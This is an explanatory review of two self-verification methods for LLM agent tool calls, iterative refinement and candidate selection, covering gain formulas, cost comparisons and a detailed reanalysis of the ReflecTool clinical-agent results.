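# Iterative Refinement and Candidate Selection for Checking LLM Tool Use, and Whether Model Capability Decides Between Them

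## Two ways for an agent to check its own tool calls

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling outside functions, such as a database query, a calculator or a booking service. Each request, including the arguments the model writes, is a tool call. Models get some of these calls wrong, and a wrong call can cost money or change a record, so developers often have the model check a call before the program runs it. Checking a call without being given the right answer is called self-verification.

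Two methods of self-verification are common. In iterative refinement, the model writes one draft of the call, then criticises and rewrites it, perhaps several times. In candidate selection, or best-of-N, the model writes several drafts independently and a judge, often the same model, picks one. *REFLECTOOL* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a study of clinical agents, reported that refinement works better for weaker models and selection for stronger ones. If that held in general, a developer could choose a method based on the model's strength alone. Some later studies support the claim, some found the opposite, and others suggest that the quality of the feedback matters more than the model's strength.

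### The agent loop

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a model inside a loop with tools and memory, so the same model is not an agent if it answers once and stops. The loop starts when a program gives the model an instruction and a list of tools with their documentation. The model writes a tool call, and the program runs it and returns an observation, meaning whatever the tool sent back. The model then reads the instruction and everything that has happened so far, and either writes the next call or finishes.

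Liao and colleagues put this in symbols. At step i the agent takes an action aᵢ with certain parameters and receives the observation oᵢ = aᵢ(parameters). The history cᵢ is the list a₀, o₀, …, aᵢ, oᵢ. The model samples its next action aᵢ₊₁ from a probability distribution π(a | cᵢ, X), where X is the task. Candidate selection relies on this sampling, which can produce different calls from the same history. An error stays in the history and can mislead later calls.

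*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, lists seven types of error from an earlier benchmark, ToolScan: too few calls, repeated calls, function names that do not exist, badly formatted output, and arguments with the wrong name, type or value. Some of these, such as calling a function that does not exist, produce an error message at once, but a wrong value often produces none. *ToolMATH* (2026) defines a wrong parameter value as one whose type fits the tool's specification but whose content is incorrect or irrelevant.

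Wrong argument values are common. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) examined 36 failures by GPT-4o on the online shop tasks in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In 55%, the agent filled in an argument wrongly or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 25% it chose the wrong kind of call, and in 19% it left part of the request undone. The benchmark's tools enforced only some rules. For example, they returned an error if a payment method wasn't in the customer's profile, but the airline's booking tool left the agent to work out how many bags the customer had to pay for.

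*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write short programs combining several tools. The agents' main failures were choosing the wrong tool, producing output in the wrong shape, and taking values from the wrong place. Programs with these faults can run to the end without an error. A tool can also return a wrong result to a correct call. *RITE* (2026) uses the term "silent error" for output that fits the expected format and raises no exception but is wrong. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited a collection of scientific tools and found that incomplete results were the most frequent problem. Checking the call beforehand cannot catch this kind of fault, because the call was correct.

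### One booking, two checks

Suppose a user asks for a hotel room in Lisbon for two guests, for three nights from 9 March. The tool is documented as `book_hotel(city, check_in, nights, guests)`, but the model drafts `book_hotel("Lisbon", "9 March", 2, 3)`, swapping the numbers of nights and guests. Both are whole numbers, so the service would accept the call, book two nights for three people and return a confirmation.

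Under iterative refinement, the program holds the draft back and sends the model the request, the documentation, the history and the draft, and asks it to find faults. The model writes that the third argument is the number of nights, that the user wants three, and that the draft has two. The program sends everything again with this criticism attached and asks for a new draft, and the model writes `book_hotel("Lisbon", "9 March", 3, 2)`. Asked again for faults, the model finds none, and the program runs the call. The result depends on the criticism. If the model had found no fault in the first draft, the program would have made the wrong booking. A model can also find an imaginary fault in a correct draft and make the call wrong.

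Systems differ in when they stop revising a call and which draft they run. Liao and colleagues have the model criticize and rewrite the call in one step. Their system stops when the model writes the same call twice in a row or reaches a maximum number of rewrites, then runs the last version. LeVine and colleagues have the model score each draft from 1 to 10 against a checklist. Their system stops when a draft scores 10, after too many rounds without progress, or after five rounds in total, then runs the draft with the highest score.

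In candidate selection, the program asks the model for the call several times from the same starting material, and the model writes each draft without seeing the others. Suppose drafts A and B have the numbers swapped, C is correct, and D has the right numbers but the wrong date. The program shows a judge the request, the documentation, the history and all four drafts, and asks for the best one. The judge picks C, and the program runs it unchanged and stops after that one round. If all four drafts had contained the swapped numbers, even a perfect judge could not have helped, because selection can only return one of the existing drafts, while refinement can produce a new one.

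### Judges, votes and tests

Majority voting uses the same drafts but no judge. The program keeps the most common answer. With the four drafts above, it would keep the swapped version, because A and B agree and no other draft matches C. Voting works when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. It also needs answers that the program can compare exactly, such as the final number in a maths problem.

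Longer outputs rarely match word for word, so voting needs adaptation. Kikuta (2026), in *What Else Needs Fixing?*, tested several ways of combining drafts on 120 tasks in which a model had to edit a structured record, such as a travel plan, after a user changed one detail. Using a model as a judge raised the share of fully correct records by 3.3 to 12.5 percentage points across six models. Keeping the draft that differed least from the others raised it by 1.8 to 7.7 points. Accepting only the changes on which all drafts agreed lowered it by 13 to 21 points, because this discarded correct edits that only some drafts contained.

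A program can also select by tests, running each candidate and keeping one that passes. This suits code, which often has a test suite. In the hotel example, running all four candidates would make four reservations, unless the service has a trial mode. Many tool-use studies use the word "verifier" for whatever scores a draft, whether that is the same model, another model, a trained scorer or a test suite. Chen and colleagues keep the word for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness and call the rest judges. The distinction is useful because a model's approval doesn't prove that a draft is correct.

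### Where the feedback comes from

Prompted revision of this kind goes back to two papers from 2023. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model with three prompts, for drafting, criticising and rewriting. Each new round includes all earlier drafts and criticisms, the loop runs for at most four rounds, and the last draft is the output. The method raised scores by about 20 points on average over seven tasks. Much of that gain came from tasks such as dialogue, which were scored by human or GPT-4 preference. On maths problems, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The gain was small because the criticism step rarely flagged errors; for 94% of the maths items, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose above five points. A tool call is more like a maths problem than a dialogue, since it is usually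 either right or wrong.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model learn from whole attempts. An actor tries the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes down what went wrong. The actor then tries again with that note in its memory, and the cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts the result. In a text-based household simulation, the method solved 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. However, it needs an environment that can be reset. Yao and colleagues left such methods out of their customer-service tests because a real agent gets only one chance to serve the customer.

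The two papers also show two sources of feedback. In Self-Refine the model writes its own. Reflexion can use execution feedback, which is what the environment returns when a call or program runs, such as an error message or a failed test. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) compared self-written feedback with feedback from outside tools. Models answered factual questions and then revised their answers using either a search engine or evidence they generated themselves. On one set of questions, ChatGPT's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 42.8 to 52.9 with search and to 46.1 without it. On another set, the score of an older model, text-davinci-003, rose from 58.6 to 64.9 with search and fell slightly to 58.3 without it.

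Self-written feedback also varies in quality. Madaan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to reverse the sentiment of a text and got a score of 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used prompts with little feedback, such as "Please re-answer", on 30 competition maths problems, and majority voting over parallel answers did better than answering again in sequence. For tool calls, *ToolCritic* (2025) sorts errors into eight types so that the feedback can identify the specific error, such as a mistake in a required argument rather than an optional one.

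Execution feedback can also miss errors. In the hotel example, the service accepts the swapped numbers, so it returns no error message. If the confirmation repeats the details, a model that checks them could detect the mistake, but only after the room is booked.

### Calls, tokens and waiting time

The simplest way to estimate the cost of each method is to count model calls. Refinement with separate criticism and rewriting takes 1 + 2k calls for k full rounds, selection by a judge among N drafts takes N + 1, and voting takes N. Counting tokens gives a better estimate, because providers charge by these word fragments. In each round of refinement, the model rereads a growing set of drafts and criticisms, while a judge reads all the candidates at once and may reason about them at length.

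The methods differ more in waiting time, because a program can request all the drafts at once, whereas each revision has to wait for the one before. Kikuta measured this with five model calls per method. Refinement took 3.5 to 6 times as long as a single draft. Using a rule to pick the most typical of five parallel drafts took less than 1.5 times as long. Using a model judge instead took 2.2 to 5.6 times as long, because judging cannot start until the drafts are ready and the Qwen models in the test reasoned for a long time while choosing. For those models, selection by a judge also cost 5.7 to 7.5 times as much as one draft, more than the other methods with the same number of calls.

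The speed advantage of parallel sampling depends on having the hardware for it. On one set of competition problems, *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) recorded 366 seconds for voting over 128 samples and 1,382 seconds for self-refinement. At a small budget, *CoRefine* (2026) found that refinement finished sooner than voting over 20 samples because it generated far fewer tokens. A small controller decided when another revision was worthwhile, and the average was 2.7 rounds. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) points out that even parallel voting takes at least as long as one complete attempt.

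A fair comparison therefore has to fix a compute budget, and how that budget is measured matters, because matching only the number of calls can favour whichever method generates more text per call. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) compares a single attempt, parallel drafts and self-revision at one, two and four times the compute used for one answer.

### What "capable" and "reliable" mean

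Studies also differ in how they define a stronger model. Liao and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2. Parameter count is useful for comparing models within a family but a poor measure across families, and developers of closed models seldom publish it. Other studies use a model's rank on general benchmarks. A third measure is first-attempt accuracy, the share of the tasks at hand that a model gets right with a single unchecked draft.

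These measures can disagree. On the shop tasks of Yao and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 21.7% and the lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 17.4%, but on the airline tasks Pro scored 14.0% and Flash 26.0%. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models on 323 tasks in a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Claude Opus 4.8 came third with 68.8%, behind Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5, but came first with 81.1% when the agents could also write and run code. First-attempt accuracy is probably the most useful of the three measures for choosing a checking method, because it determines how many drafts need correcting, but it varies with the tools and tasks a model is given.

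Average success also differs from reliability, which means succeeding on every repeated run of a task. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure reliability. It is the chance that all k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The older measure pass@k, or coverage, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

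An agent that solves every task in six runs out of ten has an average of 60%, a pass^2 (both runs succeed) of 33% and a pass@2 (at least one succeeds) of 87%. An agent that always solves six tasks in ten and never solves the rest scores 60% on all three. Selection can help the first agent much more, because when one of its attempts fails, another often succeeds. In practice the gaps are wide. GPT-4o averaged over 60% on the shop tasks in 2024 but scored below 25% when all eight runs had to succeed. Kimi K3, the best model on E-Bench without code, averaged 73.8%, with a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%.

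More capable models are not always more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task and found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. An agent that fails the same task every time counts as fully consistent on their measure. They also set the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's drafts vary, to zero where the provider allowed it. Candidate selection normally uses a higher temperature so that the drafts differ. Even so, if a small model keeps writing the same wrong call, the judge has no better call to choose.

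## Why a model's strength could change the better choice

A stronger model writes fewer wrong drafts, so revision has fewer errors to fix and more correct drafts to spoil. The stronger model may also be better at revising or judging. These effects can work against each other, and their combined result can be calculated from four rates. First-attempt accuracy, p, is the share of first drafts that are right. The correction rate, r, is the share of wrong drafts that revision makes right, and the damage rate, d, is the share of right drafts that revision makes wrong. Choice accuracy, q, is how often a judge picks the right draft when exactly one of two is right.

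### What revision adds

Suppose a model drafts 100 tool calls with p = 0.4, so 40 are right and 60 are wrong. If r = 0.25 and d = 0.05, one round of revision fixes 15 of the wrong drafts and spoils 2 of the right ones, and the total rises from 40 to 53. As a share of all tasks:

gain from revision = (1 − p)r − pd

The gain is positive exactly when p is below r/(r + d), which is 0.83 here. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* also gives the identity for selection below. It calls both results "elementary accounting" because they follow from the definitions of the rates.

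In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) writes the same condition as r > [p/(1 − p)] × d. The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 3 when p is 0.75 and 19 when p is 0.95. At 0.95, a model that spoils more than one in 19 right drafts loses accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. Reitich applied the identity to an earlier test in which GPT-4's score on 200 school maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after one round of self-correction. GPT-4 had nine wrong answers to fix, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. Any correction rate from 0 to 100% fits these two scores, so a falling score does not prove that a model cannot correct its errors.

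Further rounds help less and less. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, showed that if r and d stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards a limit of r/(r + d), the break-even point, wherever it starts. Each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − r − d, or 0.7 in the example above. To test this, they had eight models answer questions from eight datasets, then asked each question again for five rounds, showing the model only its latest answer. The measured curves closely followed the predicted ones, and changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy. A perfect check would protect every right answer, making d zero and raising the limit to 100%.

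### What selection adds

Selection needs coverage, meaning at least one right draft, and a judge that finds it:

success = coverage × the chance of choosing a right draft when one exists

The simplest case has two drafts, each right with probability p, independently of the other. Both are right with probability p², and then the judge cannot go wrong. Exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p), and the judge picks it with probability q. The chance of success is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)q. Subtracting p, the accuracy of a single draft, gives:

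gain from selection = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

Suppose two independent drafts are each correct with probability p = 0.4, and when only one is correct, a judge picks it with probability q = 0.7. The chance that at least one draft is correct, called coverage, is 0.64, and the judge then chooses a correct draft with probability 0.775. The chosen draft is therefore correct with probability 0.496, a gain of 0.096 over a single draft. A judge that guesses has q = 0.5 and adds nothing. For any given q above 0.5, the gain is largest at p = 0.5, where the two drafts most often differ in correctness.

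Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, extended this to a knockout tournament in which a model compares drafts in pairs and the winners advance. Each round adds at least p(1 − p)(2q − 1) to p, which is now the accuracy of the drafts still in the tournament. With enough drafts, the chance of success approaches 100%, provided that the model sometimes solves the question and q is above 0.5. The condition on q is demanding because it must hold for every pairing of a right draft with a wrong one on that question. A tournament can also succeed where majority voting fails, such as when a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46%.

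### A reversal in either direction

Under these formulas, the better method can change as models get stronger, and the change can go in either direction. The numbers in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| | p | r | d | q | Gain from revision | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, weaker model | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.096 |
| Example 1, stronger model | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.064 |
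| Example 2, weaker model | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.048 |
| Example 2, stronger model | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.064 | 0.048 |

Each method uses three model calls here.

In Example 1, the two models are equally good at revising and judging, and only p differs. Revision is better for the weaker model and selection for the stronger one, as Liao and colleagues reported for clinical agents. The methods tie at p = 0.5, where both gain 0.10. A larger budget widens the difference. Fifteen calls are enough for either seven rounds of revision or a knockout among eight drafts. With the same rates, revision would raise the weaker model from 0.40 to 0.80, and the knockout would raise it to 0.69. The stronger model would go from 0.80 to 0.83 with revision and to 0.94 with the knockout.

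In Example 2, the stronger model is also much better at revising. It fixes 40% of its wrong drafts and spoils only 2% of its right ones, while the weaker model spoils more drafts than it fixes. Now selection is better for the weaker model and revision is better for the stronger one. Which example is closer to reality depends on how r, d and q change as models improve.

Example 1 uses ordinary rates. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives detailed counts for six pairings of a model with a reading, maths or causal-reasoning task. Across these pairings, r ranges from 0.21 to 0.48 and d from 0.01 to 0.19. The weaker model in Example 2 has a lower r than any of the six. Stronger models may not always have a higher r, however. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that they make fewer but "deeper" errors, in how they set up a problem rather than in the arithmetic.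 Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, and a second look fixes slips more easily than setup errors.

Choice accuracy, q, could also move either way as a model improves, because the model becomes a better judge but its own drafts become harder to judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. Better problem-solvers were generally better judges, though extra ability hardly helped on hard problems. But stronger models also made errors that were harder to spot. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models' wrong answers often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models' followed consistently from an early mistake. When GPT-4o judged every model's answers, filtering out the ones it rejected helped weak and middling models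 most. On one set of fairly easy maths problems, this narrowed Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. That counts against a general rule that selection suits strong models, although a model checking its own answers has no outside judge.

### What the formulas leave out

The two-draft formula assumes that p is the same for every question and that drafts fail independently. In practice, some questions are easy for a model and others impossible, and two drafts often share a misreading of the request, so the drafts are more often right or wrong together. If ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two drafts across all tasks, the gain becomes (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)(2q − 1). At ρ = 1, the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, so selection adds nothing. At ρ = 0.5, the selection gains in Example 1 halve to 0.048 and 0.032. Selection would still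 be the better choice for the stronger model until ρ reached about 0.84.

The revision identity stays exact on a mixed set of tasks because r and d are averages over that set, but those averages may not hold for another set. In Reitich's experiments with arithmetic problems, rates pooled across difficulty levels could predict poorly when the mix of levels changed, and using separate rates for each level improved predictions on average. Reitich concludes that r and d describe a particular prompt, model and set of tasks, and are not fixed properties of a model. A developer who measures them on hotel bookings cannot assume that they hold for database queries.

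Revision and selection can also differ in cost when they use the same number of calls. In the test-time computation benchmark that supplied the identities, revision with one model cost $0.096 per maths problem, while selection among three drafts cost $0.176 under the same token cap. Zhang accounts for such differences by subtracting the cost of the extra computation from the gain, and weights damage separately from correction. If the harm of spoiling a right draft is weighted at more than 1.25 times the benefit of fixing a wrong one, revision is no longer worthwhile for the stronger model in Example 1, even if the computation is free.

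### Easy questions and strong models

An influential early comparison seems to point away from Example 1. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied Google's PaLM 2-S* on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. Prompting alone had done little to improve revision on reasoning tasks, so they trained the model to revise. They sampled 64 answers to each training problem and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They preferred wrong answers whose text resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to edit its mistakes instead of starting again.

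The researchers measured difficulty by the model's own success rate. The model answered each of 500 test questions 2,048 times, and they sorted the questions into five equal groups by the share of right answers. They then had the model write 128 answers per question and varied how many it wrote in sequence and how many in parallel. On easy questions, the model did best when it used all 128 answers for sequential revision. On harder questions, it did best with a mix, starting several chains in parallel and revising within each. Choosing the mix by difficulty matched or beat ordinary best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation.

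An easy question in this study is one with a high p, and a stronger model has more of those. If the result carried over from easy questions to strong models, revision would be the better choice for strong models, the opposite of what Liao and colleagues reported. But Snell and colleagues varied the questions and used one model, so they did not directly test a claim about models of different strength. Their method also combined revision with selection. When the trained model just kept revising, it turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones, because the earlier answers in its training sequences were all wrong. The researchers therefore used a trained verifier or a majority vote to pick an answer from the whole chain. This protected right answers from being lost to later revisions, which is the main drawback of revision when p is high.

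The result does cast doubt on Example 1's assumption that r stays fixed as p rises. If a rewrite ignores the draft and answers the question afresh, on a question with success rate p, it corrects a wrong draft with probability p and spoils a right one with probability 1 − p, so the average gain is zero. Even such a rewrite has a high r on easy questions, so r probably varies with difficulty. Revision helps only to the extent that reading the old draft makes the new answer better than a fresh attempt. Snell and colleagues suggest that revision works as a local repair, which suits drafts that are nearly right, while parallel drafts explore different approaches.

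Newer models without special training in revision have done better with parallel drafts than with sequential revision. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* found this advantage in both maths and programming, using Gemini 2.5 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the advantage in programming was largest on hard questions, which fits the earlier finding that those questions need some parallel exploration.

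That study's experiments also narrowed down the cause of the gap. Choosing the final answer in the same way for both methods did not close it, and adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text to the prompt did not lower accuracy. But models reasoned much less when given an earlier answer, and sometimes copied it word for word. Training may therefore explain part of the difference from the results of Snell and colleagues, whose model had been trained to revise its earlier answers. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) made a broader comparison across eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no method was always best.

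### The generation–verification gap

Selection by the same model relies on the idea that checking an answer is easier than writing one. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how far this holds. Their generation–verification gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after a judge has filtered or reweighted them, minus their accuracy before. If a model is right 60% of the time and 70% of the answers it approves are right, the gap is 10 points. They also defined a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the improvement still possible. In simplified form, going from 60% to 70% is a quarter of the possible 40-point improvement.

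The team sampled 128 answers per question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The models judged answers by labelling them correct or incorrect, by scoring them after written reasoning, or by comparing them in pairs. On maths problems, when the judging method was stable, such as scoring with written reasoning, the relative gap rose steadily, roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation used in a model's initial training. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Several of the smallest models, including Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, gained nothing under nearly all the judging methods.

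The relative gap can rise even if judging does not improve. In the two-draft formula, dividing the gain by the remaining errors, 1 − p, leaves p(2q − 1). This grows with p even if q stays the same, while the absolute gain shrinks once p passes 0.5. The failure of the smallest models is clearer evidence that selection needs some minimum skill in judging. When Song and colleagues varied the judge and the writer separately, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger writer, in line with the results of Zhou and colleagues. None of these results compare selection with revision, so they cannot show which method a stronger model should use.

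The gap also depends on the task. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained from filtering, but their gains were large. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles unaided, and filtering added 17 points. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Song and colleagues reasoned that checking adds little on such questions because a model either knows a fact or doesn't.

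Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a more gradual pattern. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested whether each model could state and recognise them. The models learned to recognise facts first, and their ability to state them usually caught up as training continued. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same stages on real data. They could often recognise sports scores or share prices that they could not recall, but they did both well for the best-covered events. The value of checking factual details therefore depends partly on how thoroughly a model has learned a fact, and one model can be at different stages for different facts.

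## The ReflecTool study of clinical agents, which reported a reversal

The formulas allow a reversal in either direction, so measurements are needed to show which one occurs. At the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Liao and colleagues reported that in ReflecTool, a clinical agent system, refinement suits weaker models and selection suits stronger ones. They tested both methods with a small and a large model from the same family. The two methods scored within 0.3 points of each other at each size, and at the smaller size their ranking depended on a single task.

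### The benchmark and its tools

Clinical Agent Bench has 18 tasks, which Liao and colleagues built from public medical datasets and grouped into five dimensions:

- Knowledge and reasoning: four sets of questions from medical exams and research papers.
- Multimodal: three sets of questions about medical images.
- Numerical analysis: one set of clinical calculations and three sets of questions that require searching a database of patient records.
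- Data understanding: finding medical terms in a text, extracting facts from clinical notes, and answering questions about long patient files.
- Trustworthiness: four tests of whether the agent avoids making things up, for example by recognising that a database has no answer to a question.

An agent's total score is the average of its five dimension scores, regardless of how many questions each dimension contains. Liao, Jiang and colleagues report 14,879 test questions, or about 826 per task, on the study's project page, *ReflectTool*. They set aside another 200 examples per task for the agent to practise on.

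Three of the 15 types of tool in the toolbox (plan, think and finish) are internal steps that call nothing outside the agent. The other 12 include web search, a library of medical texts, a drug database, a calculator and three models that describe or interpret images. The agent can take up to 15 actions per task.

The database tool has its own form of refinement. The agent describes the data it needs in ordinary language, and the same language model turns this description into a database query. If the query fails, the tool uses the error message to try again, up to three attempts in all. Agents that use candidate selection have this tool too, so the study does not compare refinement with selection alone.

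### Building a memory from solved cases

ReflecTool works in two stages. In the optimisation stage, which comes first, the agent practises on tasks that come with correct answers. After the agent's first attempt at a task, the model compares the attempt with the correct answer and writes a suggestion. The agent then tries again with that suggestion in its prompt. If the second attempt succeeds, the system saves it as an example for later tasks. In that case, the model also compares the two attempts and writes advice on using each tool involved, which it merges with advice from earlier tasks. If the second attempt fails, the system saves nothing.

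One practice question describes a nine-month-old girl with a seizure, and the answer is a principle of genetics. The agent first chose variable expressivity, meaning that a condition's severity varies from person to person. The suggestion was to consider pleiotropy, in which one gene has several effects, and the agent chose that on its second attempt. This was correct, so the suggestion had revealed the answer. The system would save such an attempt even if the agent had not learned to solve the problem. Liao and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that a saved attempt can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

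The advice is more general. For the library of medical texts, it includes checking retrieved information against other sources. For the calculator, the prompt that generates the advice gives the example of writing expressions in valid Python.

In the second stage, the agent works on new tasks without being given the answers. The system finds similar saved cases by comparing the words in the questions and adds them to the agent's prompt. The agent drafts an action, and the same model then verifies it using the saved cases and the advice for the relevant tools. This is self-verification, but the advice comes from earlier tasks for which the model had the right answers.

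### How the verifier changes or chooses an action

Liao and colleagues took the idea of comparing the two methods from Snell and colleagues' work on test-time compute. Both methods have a size, n, which for refinement is the maximum number of rewrites. Refinement stops early if a rewrite leaves the action unchanged.

For selection, n is the number of candidates. In the paper's notation, the verifier chooses the action it assigns the highest probability, given the history, task, saved cases and advice. In practice, the prompt instructs the model to copy its chosen action exactly.

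With n = 2, refinement takes two or three model calls per action, depending on whether it stops early, and selection takes three. The refinement prompt allows the model to change an action's arguments but not its type, so it can correct a search query but cannot replace a web search with a database lookup. Selection can make that switch if one of the candidates uses the better tool.

### Two model sizes and one decisive task

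The main experiment used Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B and set n to 2.

| | 7B, refinement | 7B, selection | 72B, refinement | 72B, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | 63.79 | 62.81 | 76.81 | 76.27 |
| Multimodal | 60.83 | 61.91 | 63.74 | 62.70 |
| Numerical analysis | 21.97 | 26.78 | 38.45 | 38.06 |
| Data understanding | 51.65 | 52.20 | 63.51 | 64.54 |
| Trustworthiness | 48.60 | 41.72 | 54.65 | 56.73 |
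| Total | 49.37 | 49.08 | 59.43 | 59.66 |

ReflecTool's total was 3.1 to 4.1 points above that of Reflexion, the strongest of the other agents in the study, and these gains were statistically significant. Liao and colleagues also report gains of more than ten points over the plain models, but the plain models could not read images, so their totals leave out the multimodal dimension. On the four dimensions that both could attempt, the gains were about 8 to 10 points.

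The difference between refinement and selection is much smaller. Refinement led by 0.29 points at 7B, and selection led by 0.23 points at 72B. The significance tests compared each method with Reflexion, not with each other, and Liao and colleagues describe the two as similar when n is 2.

Selection led in three of the five dimensions at 7B, and refinement led in three at 72B, so the separate dimensions do not follow the claimed pattern. Refinement's higher total at 7B came from trustworthiness, where it led by almost seven points. Without that dimension, selection would lead by 1.4 points at 7B and refinement by 0.2 at 72B, a reversal in the opposite direction.

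Most of the trustworthiness gap at 7B came from one task, LongHalt. Its 400 questions are about long patient files that lack the note containing the answer, so the agent should decline to answer. Qwen2-7B scored 45.25 on this task with refinement and 23.25 with selection, while the plain model scored 66.50. A small model acting as judge may prefer a definite answer to a refusal, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm this. Without LongHalt, selection would have the higher total at both sizes, by 0.7 points at 7B and 0.1 at 72B.

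Counting the tasks on which each method did better gives the claim slightly more support. Refinement did better on 11 of the 18 tasks at 7B and on 9 at 72B. But some of the differences are tiny, such as 24.68 versus 24.64 on the clinical calculations at 7B.

Chance could easily produce differences as small as those between the totals. If each task had 826 questions marked right or wrong, and the two methods' results were independent, the standard error of the difference between their totals would be about half a point, which is larger than either gap. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller because both methods answered the same questions, but repeated runs could still change which method scores higher.

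Even a clear difference between these two models would be weak evidence about model strength in general. Both come from a single 2024 family, and they differ in more than size. Liao and colleagues ran the 72B model, but not the 7B model, in a compressed form that stores each parameter in about 4 bits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy.

Model families can also differ widely in how much they gain from using tools. *Ascent* (2026) compared a fixed sequence of steps for answering questions from clinical databases with an agent that could decide which tools to use and when. With the databases in their original format, the agent raised accuracy by 26.7 points for DeepSeek models (95% confidence interval 18.7 to 35.0) and changed it by −3.0 points for gpt-oss (−11.2 to 5.3). This comparison did not involve refinement or selection, but similar intervals for ReflecTool would probably include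 zero for the difference between its two methods at both model sizes.

### Memory as a rival explanation

Liao and colleagues support their claim about model strength with an experiment that varied n, but it compared agents with and without memory, not models of different strength. They found that refinement helped more without memory and selection helped more with it. Their explanation is that refinement can fix a poor action but does little for a good one, whereas selection needs good candidates to choose from. The saved cases in memory improve the candidates, much as a stronger model might.

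The ReflecTool study also tested the system with parts removed one at a time, using Qwen2-72B on 200 questions from each of five tasks, one per dimension. The table shows average scores. The unchecked agent has no verifier, so the tool advice does not apply to it.

| What the system has | Unchecked | Refinement | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool advice, no saved cases | 52.37 | 53.25 | 53.24 |
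| Tool advice, saved cases without reflection | – | 55.32 | 55.41 |
| Saved cases with reflection, no tool advice | 54.86 | 54.24 | 55.61 |
| Saved cases with reflection, and tool advice | 54.86 | 57.01 | 60.28 |

Iterative refinement and candidate selection tied when the agent had no saved cases, but selection led by 3.27 points with the full system. Both results came from the same model, so its strength cannot explain the change. Saved cases alone did not produce it either, because the methods were almost level with saved cases but without the reflection step. The gap seems to depend more on the quality of the saved cases than on whether the agent has any.

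The scores on individual tasks give some support to the paper's explanation. On questions about patient records, the unchecked agent scored 31.87 without saved cases. Refinement raised this to 40.50 and selection to 33.33, so refinement was much better at repairing weak attempts. Saved cases raised the unchecked score to 44.00. With the full system, refinement reached 46.00 and selection reached 48.16. This matches the earlier example, in which refinement loses its advantage as first attempts improve.

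Refinement also lowered the score on a test that included absurd or misleading medical questions. Selection and the unchecked agent without saved cases both scored 52.50, while refinement scored 45.00. The tie in the average therefore combines a large gain from refinement on one task with a large loss on another.

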